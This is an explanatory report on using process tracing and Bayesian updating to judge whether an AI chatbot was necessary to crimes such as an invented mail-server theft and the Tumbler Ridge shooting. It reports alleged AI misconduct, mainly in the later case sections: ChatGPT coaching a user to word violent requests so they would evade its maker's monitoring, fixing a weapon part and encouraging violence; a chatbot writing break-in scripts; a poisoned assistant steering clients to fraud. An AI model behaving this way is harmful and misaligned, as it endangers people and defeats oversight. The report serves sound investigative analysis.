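In the mail-server theft, the intermediate event could be getting a working script. The chatbot was necessary if the fraudster could not have got in without a working script and could not have got one without the chatbot. The fraudster's two evenings of failure with the free tool are some evidence that they needed the chatbot to get a script. It is harder to show that they needed a script at all, because they might have got in with a bought password.

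Mahoney's hoop test for necessity uses an intermediate event that was enough to bring about the outcome. Any cause necessary for the outcome must also have been necessary for that event. Suppose any working script was enough to empty the badly protected server. If the fraudster could and would have got a working script elsewhere in time, the chatbot fails the test. Investigators apply this test when they check the fraudster's searches, contacts and bank account for another source.

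### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

The four categories are coarse. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, lets analysts grade evidence more finely. The rule is simplest when stated in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the analyst considers a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

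Let H be the claim that the theft would not have happened without the AI. Before opening the laptop, an analyst gives H a probability of 0.30, so the prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. The numbers in this example are invented, though a real analyst might base the prior partly on uplift studies.

H passes the hoop test if the laptop contains no break-in tool that the fraudster had already got working. If H is true, the analyst gives a 0.95 probability of finding no such tool, leaving 0.05 for a tool that had worked on other servers but would have failed on this one. If H is false, the probability is still 0.60, because many people who could have managed without the chatbot would have got their tool later, from somewhere else.

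The smoking gun is a message the fraudster sent to a friend before the theft, saying they would drop the plan unless the chatbot could get the script working. Few people write such things down, so the probability of finding such a message is only 0.30 even if H is true, compared with 0.02 if H is false.

| Evidence | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H afterwards |
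|---|---|---|---|---|
| No working tool (hoop test passed) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Working tool (hoop test failed) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| No working tool, then the message | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.91 |
| No working tool, then no message | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

In the last two rows, the probabilities and the ratio are for the second item alone, and the analyst starts from the probability of 0.40 left by the hoop test. For example, multiplying odds of 0.68 by 15 gives odds of about 10, or a probability of 0.91.

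Even after failing the hoop test, H has a 5% chance of being true. A working tool would rule out H completely only if such a tool were impossible under H, and evidence from a seized laptop is rarely that conclusive.

The numbers also illustrate Mahoney's point about rare and common evidence. Passing the hoop test would raise the probability of H from 0.30 to 0.80 if only 10% of fraudsters who could have managed without the chatbot lacked a working tool, instead of 60%. Finding no such message would cut the probability from 0.40 to 0.12 if 80% of fraudsters who depended on a chatbot wrote one, instead of 30%.

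Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. Once the analyst knows whether H is true, learning that there was no working tool should not change the chance of finding the message. This assumption may well be wrong here, since a fraudster with a working tool would be unlikely to write that everything depended on the chatbot. If such messages appeared only when there was no working tool, the hoop test would add nothing once the analyst had found the message, and the final probability would be 0.87 instead of 0.91.

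The error can be much worse when two items come from one source, such as two news stories based on the same company statement. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend judging each new item in light of the evidence already counted, which avoids assuming that the items are independent.

A probability of 0.91 that the AI was necessary also does not measure how much the AI added. Process tracing can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, part of the development institute IIED's toolkit on evidence.

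### The rivals inside "H is false"

Fairfield and Charman object to comparing a hypothesis with its bare negation. In their example, investigators find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The investigators can't sensibly estimate how likely this would be if A were innocent without first deciding who else might have done it. Finding the glove would not be very surprising if the only other plausible killer were A's bitter former spouse, who might have planted it, but it would be if the only other plausible killer were a stranger.

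The 0.60 figure in the theft example has the same problem. "H is false" covers every way the fraudster could have managed without the chatbot's answer. Splitting "H is false" into three rival explanations gives the same result for H but shows much more about the rivals.

| Explanation | Before the hoop test | Probability of no working tool | After passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft depended on the chatbot (H) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
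| The second chatbot would have been enough | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A hired helper would have been enough | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| The fraudster's own tools would have been enough | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The test nearly rules out the fraudster's own tools as an explanation but barely changes the probability that the second chatbot is the explanation, which is now about as likely as H. An analyst who compared H only with its negation would see modest support for H and might not notice which rival most needed testing next.

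Researchers can also set the prior probabilities wrongly. Bennett illustrated Bayesian reasoning with Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after the Second World War. The possible explanations were deterrence, a lack of military usefulness, and a moral taboo. Bennett wrote that the three seemed equally plausible at first glance, but gave the taboo a prior of 40% and the other two 60% between them. Fairfield and Charman reply that equally plausible explanations should each get a prior of one third.

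Equal shares depend on how finely the analyst divides the rival explanations. If H has two rivals, it starts with a probability of one third. If the analyst splits one rival into two, H drops to a quarter even though there is no new evidence.

Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors, or repeating the calculation with several priors. In the theft example, the passed hoop test and the message together multiply the odds by 23.75. A reader who began with a 0.10 probability that the chatbot was necessary ends at 0.73, and one who began at 0.50 ends at 0.96, so both now think it was probably necessary.

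### When two explanations are both true

All these calculations assume that only one explanation can be right. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, yet they were the only kind for which process tracers had explicit guidance. Zaks reanalysed Kenneth Schultz's study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France, and found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions if the explanations were related in other ways. In a 2019 addendum to his own article, Collier accepted the point and wrote that the tests are far more valuable when analysts consider these other relationships.

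Help from an AI and help from a person can be rival explanations for the same crime. Suppose the police discover that the fraudster paid an acquaintance on the day of the theft. An analyst who assumes that either the chatbot or the acquaintance made the theft possible, and starts with even odds, might put the probability of such a payment at 0.10 if the chatbot made it possible and 0.80 if the acquaintance did. Discovering the payment then lowers the probability that the chatbot made the theft possible from 0.50 to 0.11.

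But perhaps the acquaintance supplied a password that the chatbot's script needed. In that case both were necessary, and the payment is not evidence that the chatbot was unnecessary. A better list of explanations has four entries.

| Whose help was necessary? | Before | Probability of the payment | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chatbot's | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Only the acquaintance's | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
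| Both | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The probability that the chatbot was necessary, which is the sum of the first and third rows, falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. The last row includes overdetermination, where the script and the acquaintance would each have been enough alone.

This follows Fairfield and Charman's advice to turn overlapping explanations into a list of exclusive ones. Their example concerns presidents who broke a mandate for protectionist policies, either to serve voters' interests or for private gain. They divide the possibilities into five, from predominantly one motive to predominantly the other, and admit that the line between "predominantly" and "mostly" is hard to draw exactly. Necessity is easier to divide because, once the analyst has fixed the outcome and the baseline, each contribution either was necessary or wasn't.

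### The dispute over numbers

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four named tests. They think evidence differs only in strength, so an analyst should estimate directly how likely the evidence is under each explanation. They prefer to express its strength in decibels, a logarithmic scale also used for loudness. The hoop result above is 2 decibels and the message is about 12, and an analyst can add these values instead of multiplying likelihood ratios.

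They also acknowledge that assigning numbers in qualitative research involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", which can make explicit calculation less useful for complex evidence. They think such calculation is mainly useful for training analysts' intuition and showing exactly where two scholars disagree.

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed a more ambitious model in 2015 that combines statistical data from many cases with simple clues from within each one. It sorts cases into four types by what would happen with and without some treatment. Only two types are possible for a theft that took place with a chatbot's help. The case is "beneficial" (a term borrowed from medicine) if the theft would not have happened without the chatbot, and "destined" if it would have happened anyway.

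Fairfield and Charman find this cumbersome for explaining a single case, because the types are unobservable and don't show how the cause worked. The objection is fair if the aim is to find the best explanation of a revolution. It has less force when the question is whether AI was necessary, because the analyst then wants to know which of the two types the case is. The analyst still needs evidence about how the theft unfolded to tell them apart.

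Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, is much more critical of Bayesian process tracing. Its supporters had claimed, among other things, that it prevents confirmation bias and ad hoc explanations, and that the order in which analysts consider evidence doesn't matter. Zaks concludes that, in many respects, the method currently introduces more bias than it corrects, and also counts the time it takes to learn as a drawback. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) reply in *Understanding Bayesianism* with a much more positive view, and try to clarify how the method handles mutually exclusive hypotheses, more than two rivals, and explanations that researchers revise as they go.

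The claim about order is mathematically correct, since multiplying the same ratios in any order gives the same answer. But an analyst who has just read a dramatic chat log may choose a different ratio for the next item than one who started with the bank records.

Weak evidence can also add up to unjustified confidence. If H starts with a probability of 0.30, three independent clues that are each four times as likely if H is true as if it is false multiply its odds by 64. That raises its probability to 0.96. If each clue were really only twice as likely, the probability would rise to 0.77. Few people could say with confidence whether a suspicious message is twice or four times as likely under one explanation as under another.

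The numbers are probably most useful as a check on verbal reasoning. An analyst who calls a clue "strong evidence" should be able to say roughly how often it would turn up if the explanation were false. Publishing a range is safer than publishing a single figure like 0.91, which implies more precision than anyone has.

### Guarding against tests that fit the evidence

An analyst who has already read the chats can easily devise tests that a favoured explanation will pass. If the fraudster came back eleven times with error messages, an analyst who thinks the chatbot was necessary may decide that necessity predicts repeated questions. The same analyst may decide that it predicts a single perfect answer if the fraudster asked only once.

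One remedy is for the analyst to write down what each explanation predicts, and what would count against it, before looking at the evidence. Mahoney notes that some philosophies of science treat this as an especially strong form of inference. He does not think it is essential, because researchers, like detectives, often stumble on decisive clues they could not have planned for. He allows the same case to both suggest an explanation and test it, as long as different pieces of evidence are used for each. If the analyst concluded from the error messages that the fraudster might have been helpless without the chatbot, they would have to test that explanation against the bank records or earlier searches.

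Fairfield and Charman want every rival explanation listed before anyone assigns probabilities. If a new one turns up later, the analyst should start again with the full list, not just lower the probability of the favourite. Otherwise the explanation the analyst thought of first keeps an advantage that the evidence doesn't justify.

Having several analysts estimate the likelihoods separately before comparing notes also helps show exactly where they disagree. Suppose two of them disagree in the theft example only about how often a fraudster with other options would have written the message about dropping the plan. One estimates 2% and ends with a probability of 0.91, while the other estimates 10% and ends with 0.67. They can then look at messages from other fraudsters to see which estimate is closer.

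Separate estimates are less reassuring when they all come from the company that made the chatbot, because analysts who share an employer may share its bias. The company's investigators will usually have read the conversations before anyone thinks of process tracing, so they can't write the tests before seeing the evidence. An outsider who has seen only a short description of the incident could still write them.

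## What evidence would pass or fail the tests in an AI misuse incident?

Nobody seems to have published a study that explicitly applies process tracing to AI misuse. The proposed tests below adapt the general method to the mail-server theft, and nobody has tried them on incidents with known causes.

*Process Tracing*, a guide from TASO, a British charity that evaluates higher-education programmes, describes a seven-step procedure by the political scientists Ricks and Liu. The analyst completes the first five steps before collecting any evidence: listing rival explanations, building a timeline, diagramming the moments when someone made a choice, noting what else they could have chosen, and working out what would have followed. The last two steps are to look for evidence for the main explanation and then for each of its rivals.

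They also point out that tracing a choice adds little if no other outcome was possible. Almost any working script would have opened the badly protected server, so an analyst learns little from the moment the script ran. The useful moments came earlier, when the fraudster was stuck and could have turned to the second chatbot or a hired helper.

### From the obstacle to the break-in

If the chatbot helped with the theft, the fraudster met an obstacle, asked the chatbot about it, got a usable answer, acted on it, and got past the obstacle as a result. Each of these steps has its own hoop test.

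| Link | Hoop test | Evidence that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster meets an obstacle | They had not already got past it when they asked | The same method had worked for them on a similar server the week before |
| The fraudster asks the chatbot | The exchange came before the step it supposedly helped | The script ran at 9:40 p.m. and the first question came at 10:05 |
| The chatbot gives a usable answer | The answer was correct enough to work | The script crashes on an exact copy of the server |
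| The fraudster acts on the answer | The answer contained what the fraudster later used | The script that ran has nothing in common with the one in the chat |
| The fraudster gets past the obstacle | The break-in went through the point where they had been stuck | The intruder logged in with a password from another criminal |

The timing test depends on several clocks, which may not match. The AI company and the laptop may record times in different time zones, and the mail server's clock may be a few minutes off. A small error doesn't matter if the chatbot answered at 9:12 and the script ran at 9:40, but if the gap was two minutes, investigators first have to line the clocks up, for instance by comparing the times the laptop and the server recorded for the same connection.

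To test whether the AI's answer was good enough, investigators can run the script from the chat against a sealed copy of the server, set up as it was that night. If the script crashes, the fraudster may still have used a repaired version. In that case, the script on the laptop will differ from the one in the chat, and investigators will need to find out who supplied the repair. If the fraudster wrote it, they were more capable than the chat suggests.

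The last link in the causal chain, between using the AI's output and the outcome, is easy to forget. A fraudster can run the chatbot's script, get into the server and believe that the script was responsible, while the server's records show a login with a valid password.

This chain applies only to practical help. A chatbot can also encourage someone who is wavering, and an analyst would then need a different chain, in which the person's hesitation replaces the technical obstacle.

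### Evidence that the fraudster used the answer

An explanation that passes all five hoop tests is still only possible. The best smoking gun for showing that someone used the chatbot's answer is a distinctive detail carried over from it into the act. Suppose the chatbot misspelled a label in its script, and the script that ran against the server contains the same misspelling. The label has no effect on how the script works, so nobody would have arrived at the misspelling by solving the same problem independently.

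The strength of this evidence depends on how often the misspelling would appear without the chatbot. If it would appear in 90% of scripts copied from this chat and 0.1% of scripts from elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is 900. But language models learn from public text, and the chatbot may have reproduced the misspelling from a popular web page. If one in five fraudsters would have copied the script from that page, the ratio falls to 4.5. Investigators should therefore search the web for the misspelling before relying on it.

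If the same misspelling appears in the fraudster's code and the chatbot's answer, investigators should also check where it appeared first. People often paste their own code into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it, and the reply may repeat their mistakes. The misspelling is evidence that the fraudster copied from the chatbot only if it first appears in the chatbot's answer.

### Why a chat log rarely proves necessity

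Even a chat log with a matching script is only weak evidence that the chatbot changed the outcome, because the log is nearly as likely to exist if the fraudster could have managed without the chatbot as if they could not.

| Explanation | Before the match | After the match |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster did not use the chatbot's answer | 0.30 | About 0 |
| They used it but did not need it | 0.40 | 0.57 |
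| They used it and needed it | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The match raises the probability that the chatbot was necessary from 0.30 to 0.43, only because it rules out the possibility that the fraudster ignored the answer. More proof of use would leave the probability at 0.43, even if investigators found the script in the chat, on the laptop and on the server, along with a video of the fraudster pasting it.

TASO's example, a French evaluation, dealt with a similar gap. Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère wanted to know whether eight government-commissioned evaluations had changed the policies they examined. They turned the abstract tests into ten concrete ones and asked whether each evaluation's contribution was possible, probable and intense. They included intensity to avoid overstating contributions that were real but marginal. A script that saved the fraudster one evening, for example, would have contributed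 to the theft, but only marginally.

The analyst also needs evidence about the person's alternatives to the AI. The timeline most strongly suggests that the AI changed the outcome when the person failed repeatedly before the exchange, succeeded straight after it, and used no other source in between.

Repeated failure matters because people sometimes succeed on the next try by themselves. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for such cases, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as

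(successes so far + 1) ÷ (attempts so far + 2)

After two failed evenings, the fraudster's chance of succeeding alone on the third is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. After eight, it is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If the chatbot's answer had a 90% chance of working, it made success on the evening of the exchange 3.6 times as likely after two failures and nine times as likely after eight. The formula assumes that the fraudster learns nothing from failing, so it probably understates a determined learner's chance of succeeding alone.

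Even the full pattern doesn't rule out every substitute. It is good evidence that the fraudster's own skill and the sources they had already tried were not enough by that evening, but it doesn't show whether an untried source would have worked. The fraudster had an account with a second chatbot but didn't open it that night, because the first one answered. The same timeline can therefore be a smoking gun for the claim that a web search would not have been enough, but only a straw in the wind for the claim that a rival model would not have been enough.

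Chat logs can contain some evidence of whether the person needed the chatbot, such as repeated error messages or corrections of the chatbot's mistakes, but the AI company sees only what the person chose to type.

### Rivals worth testing every time

At least five other explanations deserve a test in any incident where someone consulted an AI system.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | What would count heavily against it |
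|---|---|---|
| The fraudster already knew how | Earlier successes, and precise technical questions | Basic mistakes at the same step, made in private |
| Another source supplied the method | A web page, forum or second chatbot open between the question and the act | Complete histories from all their devices with no such visit |
| A human accomplice supplied it | Messages, payments, or a sudden change in how the code looks | The fraudster told nobody and worked alone throughout |
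| The fraudster ignored the answer | The method used differs from the method in the chat | A distinctive error carried over from the answer |
| The chatbot hindered or misled them | Hours lost on bad advice, then success by an older method | The answer worked the first time |

TASO repeats the advice of the methodologists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel to be equally tough on all the explanations. An analyst can still spend less time on some than on others, dropping an explanation as soon as a decisive fact rules it out. Bennett and Checkel also warn against testing a favourite explanation first. Analysts who start from an AI company's report are especially likely to do this, because they already favour the chatbot as the explanation.

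Mistakes a person made in private are better evidence of ignorance than mistakes in the chat. A skilled person might pretend to be a confused student to get around a refusal, but has little reason to spend two evenings alone failing with a free tool.

The last rival explanation, that the chatbot slowed the attack down, gets the least attention, perhaps because nobody writes reports about such attacks. Suppose the chatbot told the fraudster to abandon the free tool and spend Wednesday on an approach that could not work. On Thursday the fraudster went back to the free tool, noticed a mistyped address, fixed it and got in. The log would contain a long conversation about breaking into this server, followed within a day by a break-in, even though the chatbot had delayed the theft.

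Combinations belong on the list too, since the fraudster may have known half the method and got the rest from an accomplice.

### Who holds the records

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it is best for | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The AI company | The wording and time of the exchange | Who was typing, and everything outside the service |
| Seized devices | Police | Failed attempts, saved files, edits to the script | Deleted files and devices nobody found |
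| Search histories | The search company, or police with the device | Substitutes the person looked for or found | Private browsing, and searches on someone else's phone |
| Network traces | The victim and its internet provider | When and how the intruder got in | What the intruder read or asked beforehand |
| Testimony | The offender, friends, accomplices | Plans, and what the person would have tried next | Whatever the witness forgot, never noticed or hides |

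Provider logs identify an account, which may not belong to the offender. Anthropic describes attackers who obtained a company's access key for an AI service and used it against other organisations for roughly three weeks. The key alone would have pointed to the company that owned it. Logs also contain offenders' boasts, which are testimony even when they appear in a log. Intruders at an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes, and the company that runs the chargers is better placed to know whether that is true.

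A provider also sees only its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* makes this point, and adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. This gap is a serious problem for a finding of necessity, because the first chatbot's maker can't see whether the fraudster also had the second one open.

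Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that how far investigators can trust their conclusions depends on what they can access. With white-box access, they have the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. With grey-box access, they have the records of a deployed system, such as its logs, prompts and actions, but not the model itself. With black-box access, they have only the system's inputs and outputs.

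In one invented incident, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's maker traces the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can reconstruct only part of the causal path from its own logs, so it has medium confidence. A regulator sees the harmful outputs but can't tell whether the cause was in the model or its inputs, and the model has since changed, so the regulator's confidence is low.

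Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The full text given to the model is among the first to go, and is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. Ordinary logs are easy to recover if they exist, but often they don't. The weights and training data last longest, but usually only the model's developer has them. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, which should make missing logs less common, although an ordinary chatbot may well fall outside that category.

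According to the paper, which is a position paper, nobody has yet evaluated its workflow on a body of real investigations. It is also about AI systems that fail, so it ranks access by how well an investigator can explain the model's behaviour. In a misuse incident, the model often did what the person asked, and investigators need to work out what the person would have done without it. Evidence of that is more likely to be on the person's laptop or in their bank records than in the model's weights. Police who have a fraudster's devices could therefore be better placed than the company that has the model to judge whether the fraud needed the model, though the company is better placed to judge what the chatbot wrote.

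One recommendation that applies well to AI misuse incidents is to grade each claim separately instead of giving one level of confidence for the whole report. The firm's report on the invented incident does this. A report on the mail-server theft could likewise assign high confidence to the claim that the fraudster used the chatbot's script and low confidence to the claim that they needed it.

### When finding nothing counts

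Using an AI's output tends to leave evidence, such as a file or a copied mistake. It is harder to establish from patchy records that the output was necessary, because that depends heavily on the absence of alternatives, such as a working tool from before the exchange or a second source during it.

TASO repeats Bennett and Checkel's example of feeling in a pocket for change. Finding none is strong evidence that there is none, because a hand in a pocket rarely misses a coin. In general, if d is the chance that a search would have found something that was really there, and the search never produces false finds, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is

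1 − d

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the fraudster did or did not consult another source between the chatbot's answer and the break-in. If police have the laptop, the phone and the full browsing history, d, the chance that they would find evidence of another source if there was one, might be 0.9. Finding nothing then cuts the probability of another source from 0.50 to 0.09. If they have only the laptop, and d is 0.5, finding nothing cuts that probability only to 0.33. Either search could lead to a report of "no evidence of other sources", so investigators should also report where they looked.

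The length of the gap also matters, because a longer gap leaves more time for activity that no device recorded. There is time for one quick search between 9:12 and 9:40, but much more could happen in three days.

Bennett and Checkel separate evidence that is unavailable from evidence that contradicts an explanation. Unavailable evidence limits how confident anyone can be. If the fraudster's phone can't be recovered, examining the laptop won't bring the probability of necessity close to certainty. When evidence contradicts an explanation, the analyst has to revise the explanation, and the bigger the revision, the more important it is to test it with new predictions. Otherwise the analyst can explain away any awkward fact. For example, an analyst who finds a working tool on the laptop might say that the fraudster didn't know how to use it. That could be true, but it predicts failed attempts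 to use the tool, and the analyst should look for them.

A deleted history is hard to interpret. It may have contained another source, but someone planning a theft has good reason to delete everything. Selective deletion is more informative. If the fraudster deleted their messages with one acquaintance but kept the chatbot conversations, the acquaintance is worth investigating.

### What people say about their own use of AI

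Investigators can ask the fraudster whether the chatbot changed the outcome, but a randomized trial gives some reason to distrust such answers, even from people with nothing to hide.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. Participants spent about an hour using Anthropic's Claude Code to estimate how an advisory programme had affected farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended either expanding or ending the programme (Cornelißen, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

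They had to make four analytical decisions, such as which measure of productivity to use, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's leaning changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, so at least 72 in every 100 decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently. Investigators can rarely know the counterfactual this directly in a real incident.

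Afterwards, participants' memory of their decisions was mostly accurate, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less direct. Its leaning on the recommendation shifted the result by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, its leanings on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An interviewer who asked only about the recommendation could easily have missed how the agent shaped it.

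If people who relied on an AI mention it 15% of the time, an offender who relied on one has a 0.85 probability of not mentioning it, compared with at most 1 for an offender who didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.85, so an offender's silence would lower a 0.50 probability of reliance to 0.46. Silence is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot didn't matter. Arguments repeated from the chat are more useful evidence, because investigators can check a suspect's notes and statements for phrases borrowed from it.

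Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), presents it as a test of the common assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work. The trial is small, and Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The bigger problem for investigators is that choosing between two reasonable statistical methods is unlike being stuck. A fraudster who failed for two evenings and then succeeded with a chatbot's script probably remembers where it came from. The researchers also asked participants to justify their choices, which is different from asking whether the agent had influenced them. Interviewers may do better with narrow questions, such as where the script came from and what the fraudster tried just before it, than with a general question about why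 they attacked the server as they did.

Other research is mixed on how well people notice such influence. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, argues that AI can subtly bias people's reasoning, often without their noticing, even when they are trying to watch for it. By contrast, Eder (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that people recognised and acknowledged the influence of an AI that built its arguments around their personal circumstances, though they did not necessarily resist it. People who rated their own expertise as low reported more influence and changed their decisions more, so their reports were at least roughly right.

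Offenders also have motives to lie that none of these participants had. A defendant may blame the chatbot to look less capable, or hide having used it because the conversation shows planning. If the fraudster tells a friend before the theft that the plan depends on the chatbot, that is stronger evidence than the same statement in a police interview, because the fraudster had less to gain by telling the friend.

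### Running the prompts again

Investigators can also send the fraudster's messages to the chatbot again to help check whether a screenshot of a chat is plausible, or send them to a different model to help check whether it would have given a usable answer. Resending the messages to the chatbot works best with the exact version the fraudster used.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider can update or retire the model involved in an incident without telling anyone, so that an outside investigator ends up examining a different system. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record connecting an observed output to the model version, settings and retrieved material that produced it. Investigators need more than the version's name because the output can also depend on hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and any tools the model could use.

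Even the right version may answer differently each time, since chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so a single replay is weak evidence. Suppose investigators send the fraudster's request to the second chatbot 20 times and it refuses every time. By the usual 95% standard, the true chance of a usable answer could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, a fraudster who made eleven independent attempts would have had about an 80% chance of getting at least one usable answer. Twenty refusals therefore don't prove that the second chatbot was no substitute.

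Conversations are also hard to replay with a second chatbot. The fraudster's third message responded to the first chatbot's second answer, so it may make no sense as a reply to the second chatbot. Someone has to play the fraudster and improvise, and a security expert will tend to ask better questions than the fraudster would have. A novice with skills similar to the fraudster's would be a fairer stand-in, and several novices would be better than one.

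Replay is most reliable when the fraudster downloaded an open model and ran it on the laptop. Police then have the exact file that produced the answer, perhaps with its settings, and no company can change it. But no provider has a log of the conversation, so if the fraudster deleted the chat, investigators may have no record of what the fraudster asked.

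## What do the tests show in attacks and plots where a chatbot was used?

The public seldom sees an attacker's chat log, devices and bank records together. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* points out that security agencies often don't release the details of how attackers used AI. The details that do emerge can be misleading. The man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities, and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a fallen cigarette. Neither would have helped anyone light a fire. The chats may be evidence of his state of mind, but nothing suggests he used ChatGPT's output to start the fire.

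Four other cases have enough evidence for at least some of the tests: a school shooting in Canada, a jihadist assault in Nigeria and two explosions in the United States. The evidence grades here are informal judgments based on public accounts. No court or investigator has adopted them, and new records could change them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. She then attacked a nearby secondary school. She killed eight people in all and wounded 27 before killing herself.

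Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their amended complaint of 8 December 2026 quotes her chat logs, and ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) summarises it. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, and that it helped in several ways:

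- It helped her fix a fault in a homemade ammunition magazine that she is thought to have used in the attack.
- On the day of the attack, in a chat titled "School Shooting Timing", it told her when such attacks usually happen.
- It said that killing enough people would make her "infamous" and "worshipped", and it wrote a mock news story and a Wikipedia entry based on her wish to kill.
- It coached her on how to avoid detection.

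The last allegation follows from an event in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the earlier complaints, described by Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI closed the account, and she signed in with another. The amended complaint says she told ChatGPT why she had lost the first one, and that it advised her how to word violent requests so they would attract less attention.

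OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits a day before the plaintiffs filed the amended complaint. It accused them of quoting her conversations selectively, and said that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help over 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post based on TechCrunch's reporting.

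The quoted words are probably accurate, because OpenAI holds the full logs and could easily expose an invented quotation. But the plaintiffs chose the worst passages, and a passage can read differently alongside the messages around it.

### What each kind of help could have changed

At least three outcomes matter: whether Van Rootselaar attacked the school at all, how many people she killed and wounded, and whether anyone able to stop her learned of the plan in time. A sensible baseline is a scenario in which ChatGPT refused every violent request, but the web, other chatbots and the people she knew were still available to her.

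| Alleged help | Outcome it could have changed | Evidence that she used it | Evidence that she needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the magazine | Number of victims | Passes the hoop tests, but no smoking gun | Straw in the wind |
| Advice on timing | Number of victims | Straw in the wind | Almost none |
| Encouragement | Whether she attacked | Straw in the wind | Straw in the wind |
| Avoiding detection | Whether anyone found out in time | Passes a hoop test | Weak, because OpenAI had not reported her first account |

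The magazine is the best evidence of use. If the complaint is right, she asked ChatGPT about a technical problem before the attack, got an answer, and then used the part she had asked about. Police who have the magazine could apply a smoking-gun test by checking whether she made the change that ChatGPT suggested.

It is less clear that she needed the help. When she asked, she already had the magazine, or at least a design for it. That suggests she had some skill or another source, unless ChatGPT had also supplied the design. A faulty magazine might have reduced the number of victims, but it probably would not have prevented the attack, since she had made her plan long before the fault arose.

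The advice on timing proves very little, because almost anyone who plans to attack a school goes when the pupils are there. Suppose 98 in 100 such attackers would choose school hours after receiving this advice, and 95 in 100 would choose them without it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.03, so the match between the advice and the attack barely changes the odds that she relied on it. Evidence that she changed her plan, such as an earlier note naming a different hour, would be far more informative. The order of events also matters, because if she asked the question after killing her mother and half-brother, the violence had begun before she received the advice.

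The mass shooting at Florida State University presents the same difficulty. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports, citing chat logs the magazine obtained, that the defendant received tactical advice from ChatGPT just before opening fire. Advice this late can change the details of an attack, and perhaps how many people are killed or hurt, but the person asking has usually already decided to attack.

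The alleged coaching was about avoiding OpenAI's own monitoring. It may have kept her second account open, and she kept discussing mass murder with ChatGPT for months. Investigators could test whether she used the advice by comparing the wording of her requests before and after she received it. But the coaching could have kept the police away only if OpenAI would have reported the second account after noticing it. The company had closed the first account without telling the police, so it might have done the same with the second.

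### Would she have attacked without ChatGPT?

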